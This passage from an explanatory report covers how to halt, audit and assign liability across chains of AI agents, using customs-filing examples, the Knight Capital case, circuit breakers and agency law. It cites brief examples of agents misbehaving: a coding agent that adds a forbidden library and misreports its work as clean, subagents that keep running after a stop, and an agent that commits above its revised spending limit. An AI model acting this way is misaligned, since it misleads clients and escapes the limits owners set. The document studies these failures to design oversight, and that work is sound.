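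The retailer must also revoke Bidder 2's authority to file and its access to the invoices, along with any access Bidder 2 has passed to its translator. Reid and colleagues warn that when a supervising agent is stopped, the agents it launched can keep running unnoticed. The stop signal should therefore pass down the whole chain, and each agent should have a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

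Agents also need to check their authority before each commitment. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a long negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

News of a revocation takes time to reach every agent. If each agent asks the one above it every ten minutes whether its mandate is still valid, the news can take 30 minutes to pass from the retailer through its own agent and Bidder 2 to the translator. A translator that spends $2 a minute could spend $60 in that time. If every agent checked a shared register instead, the longest delay would be ten minutes, but a failure of the register could halt all the work. On the open internet, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce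 the problem, but they don't suit long-running agents well.

The retailer can now give the 40 unfiled declarations to another contractor, preferably one that uses a different model. It should send the original invoices rather than Bidder 2's drafts, which could contain the same error or a hidden instruction. It should also find out which step went wrong before asking anyone to repair it. In one incident that Shaikh and colleagues describe, the platform reopened five components when only two were faulty, and the other three had been working until agents changed their code.

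If the replacement charges $7 instead of $5.50, moving the 40 declarations costs an extra $60. Cancelling the 15 drafts at the agreed fee of $1 each brings the total to $75. Suppose one in ten of the 40 declarations would lead to a $500 fine if the alarm is right. Moving them would then save $2,000 in fines, so it is worth doing even if there is only a 4% chance that the alarm is right.

The 20 filed declarations are harder to deal with because the retailer can submit corrections but can't undo an inspection or a fire. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed pairing each step of a long transaction with an action that compensates for it, such as a refund for a payment or a cancellation for a booking. If the transaction fails partway, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. A retailer could have its agent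 name the compensating action before each step and ask for human approval when there isn't one.

The retailer may also have to honour or cancel contracts that its own agent has already made. Suppose the agent orders 300 translations at $4 each when it needs only 30. Honouring all the contracts would cost $1,200, while cancelling 270 for a fee of $1 each and keeping the rest would cost $390. Without a cancellation clause, the retailer would have to negotiate, and the translator may already have turned down other work.

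Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before a deal between agents becomes final. This gives both owners time to notice a mistake, but a contractor can't safely start work until the period ends. A 24-hour wait would be useless for a declaration due the same evening.

### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

Stock trading has a much longer history of software making binding commitments faster than people can follow. Before 1 August 2012, a technician at the American broker Knight Capital failed to copy new code to one of the servers that sent out its orders. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the old code once made the server stop when it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved that function and never retested it.

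The server therefore kept sending orders that were already complete. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Courthouse News reports that Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million.

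Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them on arrival. Knight's engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the old fault to those servers too. Exchanges cancelled trades in only a handful of stocks, so Knight had to sell most of its unwanted positions at a loss.

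The market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. A broker must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. It must also control these checks itself. The rule's purpose, as quoted by Seward & Kissel, includes protecting other traders and the financial system as well as the broker.

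This rule already applied to Knight when its software failed, and in 2013 the SEC fined the firm $12 million, its first penalty under the rule. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. A marketplace for agents could run similar checks on price, total commitments and duplicates before a contract becomes binding. Like the spending caps in a mandate, these checks need to run outside the agent and be able to block it. The Knight case shows what can happen when they can't block orders, but we can't infer from it how many losses the rule has prevented elsewhere.

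### Circuit breakers and their side effects

A circuit breaker pauses a whole market. In the United States, trading generally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the rest of the day. Even a brief pause may help. During the Flash Crash, an automatic five-second halt in an important stock-index future gave buyers time to return, and its price then began to recover.

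The prospect of a halt can also make people rush to trade before it starts. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that this rush could push prices towards the limit, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. The market was already under pressure, so this doesn't prove the breaker caused the falls, but the two limits were so close that traders had good reason to hurry.

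The American circuit breaker worked better in March 2020, when it paused trading four times. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Halting trading in only part of a market can cause other problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual stocks and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard to price funds that held the halted shares.

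A marketplace for agents could run into the same problems. If it suspends any contractor rated below 70%, buyers may leave when a contractor's rating falls to 72%, and the contractor loses its work before anyone has checked what went wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the thresholds of circuit breakers on shared resources so that agents can't exploit them. A hidden threshold would also keep an honest contractor from knowing why it had been suspended or pointing out that the rule was faulty. The marketplace could compromise by publishing the rule, keeping the exact threshold secret, and having a person review each suspension.

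### Where the comparison with trading fails

An exchange can stop all trading in its own market at once. But agents' contracts may pass through several marketplaces, payment companies and private connections, and no single operator can halt them all. Reid and colleagues found no standards body that had brought these operators together. They also consider it unclear whether an operator that ordered a wider halt would have legal protection.

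Share prices provide a common signal within seconds. Customs declarations have no equivalent index, and a wrong tariff code may take a month to discover. A circuit breaker could react to a sudden surge in contracts or spending, but it would miss a contractor that was filing the wrong code at its normal pace.

Pausing an agent can also cause different problems from halting stock trading. An investor who can't trade for 15 minutes still owns the same shares, but a retailer whose customs agent stops for a day may miss a ship and owe storage fees, and pausing a hospital's purchasing agent could delay medicines. For work like this, a supervisor needs a backup contractor or a person ready to take over before it can safely switch an agent off.

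## Assigning responsibility along a chain of agents

Once the retailer has stopped the damage, it has to find out who should pay for it. Suppose the agent that left the lithium batteries out of an invoice was translating it for Bidder 2. Bidder 2 filed the declaration, and the retailer now owes $20,000 in fines and storage. A different company owns each of the three agents. The retailer needs to know what each agent did, which of those acts caused the loss, and which owner is legally liable. A complete log can show what happened, but it doesn't determine who is liable.

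### Linking each handover to the one before

The retailer has a contract with Bidder 2 but none with the translator, and may not know that the translator was involved. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose making every handover a new signed contract. When Bidder 2 passes on the translation, both agents sign a record of the task, the limits, the acceptance test and the evidence the translator must supply. A digital fingerprint, like the one in an AP2 mandate, identifies each contract. If the translator's contract includes the fingerprint of Bidder 2's contract with the retailer, an investigator can follow the chain back to the original instruction. The formal definition of a contract in RAILS has no field for that fingerprint, so implementers need to make sure it is included.

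In one example, a logistics agent may book freight space up to a maximum fee. It hires a broker agent, the broker hires a carrier agent, and the carrier commits to a port slot above the maximum. The port has done what it agreed to do, and nobody can easily undo the booking. Under RAILS, each handover gets its own verdict, and each agent's track record reflects both its own work and its choice of subcontractors. The contracts would show how far down the chain the limit was passed. If the carrier's contract included the limit, the carrier broke its terms. If the broker left it out, the carrier did what it had agreed to do and the broker is at fault.

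RAILS also grades evidence. An agent's unsigned account of its own work ranks lowest, and a signed account ranks just above it. A signed statement from a third-party witness and a receipt from an outside system with no stake in the result rank next, and neither outranks the other. Logs from protected hardware rank higher, and mathematical proof ranks highest. The parties agree on a minimum grade, and any checker that relied on evidence below it loses its vote.

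In a hypothetical $1,500 software job, a coding agent fixes a bug but adds a library that its contract forbids. It reports that it resolved the issue without breaking anything. A language-model judge accepts the report and passes the work, but its vote doesn't count because it relied on the agent's account. An automatic check finds the forbidden library, and the client withholds $200 to cover its removal.

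This result doesn't clearly follow from the protocol's default rule, which is a weighted majority. Three of the remaining checks tested whether the agent had kept to its limits, and it passed two of them. Under the default rule, the agent should have been cleared unless the failed check carried more weight than the other two combined. A working system would need an explicit rule that one clear breach is enough to find an agent at fault.

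Signatures prove who endorsed a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement may still be false. If the translator signs "no dangerous goods", the chain will preserve that error. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, both of Evolutionairy AI, prove only that no significant payment rests on evidence below the agreed grade, assuming that checkers report honestly what they relied on. They acknowledge that the verdict may be wrong or the witness dishonest. The contract may also be wrong. If the retailer's own agent had described the goods as harmless in the first contract, every later agent could have met its terms.

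### What a record has to contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five things an investigator needs from a record, with measures for each.

| Question | Main measures | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of the necessary details for each | The log shows a translation request but not the text |
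| In what circumstances? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, in the log | A rejected first filing left no trace |
| Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules that the log can settle | No entry shows whether anyone approved the translator |
| Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility | The log stops at Bidder 2 |
| Can anyone trust the record? | A scale from no protection to signed entries | Bidder 2 can edit its own log |

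A single missing detail can make a rule impossible to check. If the mandate requires approval for subcontractors and the log has no field for approvals, no one can tell from the log whether Bidder 2 complied, however many entries it has. A high score on one measure can also hide a low score on another. Suppose the retailer samples 100 past filings and finds all of them in the log, but can trace only 30 from its own instruction to the translator. The log's coverage of actions is 100%, but its coverage of responsibility is 30%.

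Keeping good records doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report that a system which checked each tool call and signed a record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. However, the system recorded the agent that made the call more reliably than the delegators above it. The added time is therefore a fair guide to the delay from logging one company's agent, but not to the effort of getting several companies to keep compatible records.

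They also cite a scan that found 617 security weaknesses in six prominent open-source agent projects, 44% of them critical. Most involved tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. Insecure software is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs, but the scan did not test the logs.

### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Even with a complete log, an investigator still has to find the cause of a failure. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues defined the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. They built the "Who and When" benchmark from failures in 127 multi-agent systems, with the responsible agent and step in each failure labelled by people. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Models were better at finding the agent when given the whole log at once,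 and better at finding the step when they went through the log step by step.

Later methods improved on this. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, also from 2025, Alva West and colleagues had a model suggest a hidden cause for a failure, propose a correction and predict whether the correction would have prevented it. The model found the step at fault in about 47% of failures from automatically designed systems and 29% of those from hand-built ones, compared with 17% and 12% for a simpler method. Such results can help an engineer decide where to look first, but they are far too unreliable for deciding which owner loses its collateral.

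Rerunning the job is a more direct test. The investigator can give Bidder 2's agent a corrected translation and see whether it declares the batteries. Because the agent may act differently each time, one rerun isn't enough. If it declares them in 19 of 20 runs with the corrected text and only 1 of 20 with the original, the omission almost certainly caused the failure. But Bidder 2's owner has to cooperate, and may have replaced the model since.

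Sometimes the log doesn't show which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can recognise its text later. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, its accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while other methods reached at most 4.2%. The method works only if the agents' operators build in the signal beforehand, and knowing who wrote a passage does not show whether the passage caused the loss.

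A loss may also have more than one cause. The translator dropped the warning, but Bidder 2 could have caught the omission by comparing the invoice with the product file. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the fine. Under the benchmark's definition, the translator is responsible because its error came first, but a court could hold both owners responsible.

### Dividing a decision into shares

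In *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, Sun (2026) calculates each agent's share of responsibility from how much of a decision it passed on. Suppose the retailer's agent passes 80% of a decision to Bidder 2, which passes half of that to the translator. The retailer's agent is then responsible for 20% of the decision, and Bidder 2 and the translator for 40% each.

To generalise this, let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on up to *a*ₖ be the fractions passed on at each of *k* handovers. Sun gives contractor *j* the weight

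*w*ⱼ = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ⱼ × (1 − *a*ⱼ₊₁),

and gives the last contractor the product of all the fractions. One of Sun's lemmas states that these weights add up to 1, but they don't. In the example, Bidder 2 gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the translator gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 0.8. When the weights are added, the intermediate terms cancel and leave *a*₁, whereas the printed proof has 1. The formula omits the share that the first delegator kept. Adding a weight of 1 − *a*₁ for that delegator, here 0.2, repairs the lemma.

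The omission also affects Sun's upper limit on any one agent's share, 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ, where *m* is the largest fraction passed on. The limit holds for the contractors, although a step in its proof fails. In the example, that step caps Bidder 2's weight at 0.16, but the weight is 0.4. The limit does not hold for the first delegator. If two handovers each pass on 10%, the limit is 19%, but the first delegator keeps 90%. Sun has published a plan for experiments with the framework, but the April 2026 version contains no results.

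It is also unclear what a fraction of a decision means in many jobs. A fund manager can blend an agent's proposed investments with its own in any proportion, but a tariff code can't be blended so that 40% of it comes from the translator.

Even when control can be divided into clear shares, those shares don't measure fault. Fault depends on what each party had a duty to do, whether it took reasonable care, and whether its lapse caused the loss. The translator may be entirely at fault if it dropped a warning it had agreed to include, or blameless if Bidder 2 sent it an invoice with the warning cropped out. A retailer's agent that hands a decision entirely to an obviously unqualified contractor gets a share of zero, even though hiring that contractor was the mistake. If courts used these shares to divide losses, owners could reduce their liability by supervising less.

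### When an agent can bind its owner

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as estate agents and company managers. It assumes the agent is a legal person, so it doesn't apply directly to software. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses it as a source of principles instead, drawing mainly on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law.

Actual authority is the permission the principal gave, as the agent reasonably understands it. It includes steps necessary or incidental to the task, so permission to file a declaration probably covers asking the supplier for a missing document. Instructions always leave gaps, and a human agent sometimes has a duty to ask what the principal wants. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so they ask more often, though every question reduces the benefit of delegating.

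Under apparent authority, a principal is bound by its agent's contract if the principal's own words or conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The agent's own claim to have authority isn't enough. Suppose the retailer limits its agent to $50 per contract and the agent signs one for $70. If the retailer has paid for six similar contracts at $70, the contractor has good reason to believe the agent had authority. If the contractor received a signed mandate with the $50 limit, it doesn't have good reason to believe this. A limit that the contractor can read therefore protects the retailer better than one hidden in its agent's instructions.

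A principal ratifies an unauthorised deal by accepting it afterwards. If the retailer learns of the $70 contract and uses the work anyway, it has probably ratified the deal, including the price, because it can't keep the benefits and reject the rest. A principal must normally know the important facts before it can ratify, so it is less clear whether the retailer ratifies the deal when its accounting software pays the invoice automatically. The retailer should object as soon as a person discovers the contract.

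The same principles are a starting point for subcontracting. Kolt explains that an agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an emergency when the agent can't reach the principal. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. By analogy, Bidder 2's owner would be responsible to the retailer for the translator's omission. But an independent business that supplies a service isn't necessarily an agent in the legal sense, so the retailer should write this responsibility into the contract.

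### Contracts that no person read

American law has accepted contracts between programs for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also recognises such contracts, as long as the law attributes the program's action to the person it would bind. The retailer therefore can't escape the $70 contract just because nobody read it, but it can still argue that its agent's action wasn't attributable to it.

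The 1999 act also lets an individual undo certain mistakes made while dealing with a program that gave no chance to correct them. This could help someone who typed 100 instead of 10, but it doesn't help a company whose agent made the same mistake with another agent.

The leading case on programs that trade at a mistaken price is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using a program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the outside prices it used to generate offers, leaving few offers in the market. Quoine's software then automatically bought ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the going rate for customers whose positions it was closing. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the program couldn't find enough market data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

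A court may set aside a contract if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. The majority reasoned that a program knows nothing, so the court should examine what its programmer knew or believed between writing the program and the trade. B2C2's programmer hadn't set the price to exploit someone else's mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who saw the price would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

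The majority's approach depended on the program being deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. A language-model agent can offer a price that its developer never considered. If Bidder 2's agent offers to file for $0.55 instead of $5.50 and the retailer's agent accepts, a court would learn little about the deal from what either developer believed. Mance's test seems easier to apply here, because a court can ask whether a sensible person would have noticed the mistake.

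In 2024, the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an action that this person could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but a marketplace could put the same rule in its terms. For instance, it could require both agents' owners to confirm any price below half the usual price.

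Owners can also be liable for their software's false statements. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the $812 dispute mentioned earlier, a chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that Bidder 1's owner would struggle to avoid responsibility for its agent's claim of a 90% chance of success.

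### Where agency law stops helping

Much of agency law is designed to keep a self-interested person loyal through pay, supervision and the threat of punishment. Kolt argues that these tools fit AI agents poorly. Software isn't necessarily motivated by money or reputation, and programming it to be could create the conflicts of interest that the law is meant to prevent. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which a bonus won't fix. Supervision is difficult when agents act faster than people can follow. The argument about money is weaker when the agent's owner pays the penalty, because the owner can test the agent or replace its model.

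Kolt also warns against copying the rule that links a principal's liability to its control over the agent. Citing the philosopher Matthew Oliver, he argues that the rule would let operators of AI agents avoid liability by failing to control them. Sun's weights would also give operators an incentive not to control their agents.

Other parts of agency law transfer better. A principal can be liable for harm caused by its negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A retailer that let its AI agent hire an unlicensed customs contractor could be liable under a similar rule. The rule for human agents covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents that behave unpredictably. If courts required an owner to have foreseen the exact mistake, few victims could recover damages. A better test might be whether the owner should have foreseen the general kind of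 failure, such as a wrong description of dangerous goods.

Agency law also expects more skill from specialists than from generalists. Kolt worries that applying this rule to AI could discourage large, well-funded developers from building specialised agents and leave the work to companies with fewer resources. A specialised customs agent should handle customs filings better than a general assistant, but a rule that penalises companies for building specialised agents could make those filings less safe.

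### One loss and several companies

In the lithium battery case, the retailer, the two contractors' owners and the companies that supplied the models might all share responsibility.

| Company | Possible reasons for liability | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | US customs law requires importers to take reasonable care; it may have chosen or supervised badly | It checked the contractor and supplied correct documents |
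| Bidder 2's owner | Its contract with the retailer; its choice of translator | The contract caps what it owes |
| Translator's owner | Its contract with Bidder 2; negligence, if someone was hurt | It has no contract with the retailer |
| Model suppliers | A defective product or a broken promise about the service | The customer's instructions or tools caused the error |

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to all of these companies. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law therefore doesn't make any of the companies automatically liable, and it doesn't divide the $20,000 among them.

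The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. But only individuals can claim, mainly for injury and for damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. A dock worker injured by a battery fire could claim under the directive, but the retailer couldn't use it to recover its fine.

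The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems but does not settle who compensates whom, so contracts and national law still decide most disputes between businesses. In the United States, a proposed AI Agent Accountability Act was announced in October 2026 but would create no duties unless Congress enacted it.

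Supplier terms can matter more than any of these laws. Business software contracts commonly limit what the supplier owes to one year's fees and exclude indirect losses. At 100 declarations a month and $5.50 each, the retailer pays Bidder 2 $6,600 a year, so under such a cap the retailer would bear at least $13,400 of the $20,000 itself. If Bidder 2 pays the translator $1 per invoice under a similar cap, it can recover at most $1,200 of the $6,600 it owes the retailer. Some terms also require the customer to cover claims against the supplier. The retailer should try to negotiate a cap based on the possible loss instead of the fee. These terms generally wouldn't limit an injured dock worker's claim, because the worker never agreed to them.

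### Comparing rules for dividing the loss

Suppose the translator drops a warning on 1% of invoices for dangerous goods, and each omission costs $20,000. The expected loss is $200 per invoice. For $5, the translator could add a required dangerous-goods field, which would prevent 90% of the omissions and reduce the expected loss by $180. The retailer could get the same protection by paying a customs broker $100 to check each invoice. A good rule would lead the translator to add the $5 field and would ensure that anyone injured is compensated.

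The simplest rule makes the deployer, the company that puts an agent to work, pay for the harm. Every owner in a chain has deployed an agent, so the rule must also specify which one pays. The retailer is the natural choice because it started the job and a victim could sue it without tracing the chain. The main objection is that the retailer would pay for a mistake by a translator it may never have heard of, and might spend $100 on a broker because it could not require the $5 field. Supporters can reply that the retailer chose to delegate and could demand the field in its contract with Bidder 2. This reply is stronger for a large retailer than for a small one that has to accept standard terms.

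Kolt would look at which company was able to prevent the harm and which has the resources to pay for it. Guido Calabresi made a similar case in 1970 for placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. In this example, that is the translator. But if the translator's owner has only $500 to lose, the $5 field reduces the owner's expected loss by only $4.50, so the owner has no financial reason to pay for it. Courts would also have to work out after each accident who could have prevented it, and automatic methods for finding causes aren't reliable enough to help much. Regulators or marketplaces could make this easier by assigning duties in advance. If translators must copy every dangerous-goods warning and filers must reject a form with that field blank, a court only has to find out who broke their duty.

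Joint liability lets the victim claim the full loss from any responsible company, which can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose a dock worker's injuries cost $100,000, and a court puts 20% of the fault on the retailer and 40% on each contractor's owner. If each company owed only its own share and the translator's owner had $500, the worker would receive $60,500. With joint liability, the worker receives the full $100,000 if either of the others can pay it. The retailer may then bear most of the loss despite having only 20% of the fault. This seems unfair, but someone has to bear the missing $39,500, and the retailer, unlike the dock worker, had some say in who worked on the shipment. The rule also gives solvent companies a reason to avoid contractors that couldn't pay for their mistakes, though this could shut out small, careful contractors that lack insurance.

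Strict liability makes an owner pay for the harm its agent causes even if the owner took reasonable care, so courts don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care for a new kind of software. It works best with compulsory insurance, because an owner with $500 can't pay a $20,000 claim. An insurer that adds 25% to the expected loss would charge the translator $250 per dangerous-goods invoice without the required field and $25 with it. The translator would save $225 in premiums by spending $5, however little money its owner had.

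The strongest objection is that insurers don't yet have the claims data to set such premiums, and a flat premium would give the translator no reason to add the field. But an insurer can make the field a condition of cover without knowing exactly how many losses it prevents. The higher cost may still drive some translators out of this work. That is reasonable if they can't do it safely at a price customers will pay, but wasteful if the insurer has greatly overestimated the risk. Strict liability also still requires proof of which agent caused the harm, so the signed records are needed either way.

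A combination of rules seems better than any single one for dangerous cargo. The retailer could be liable to injured outsiders, with a right to recover from whichever owner broke its duty, and every owner could be required to carry insurance. That arrangement would be excessive for a wrong tariff code on 400 chairs. The $10 penalty in Bidder 2's contract is enough for that error, because a dispute over fault would cost more than the mistake.
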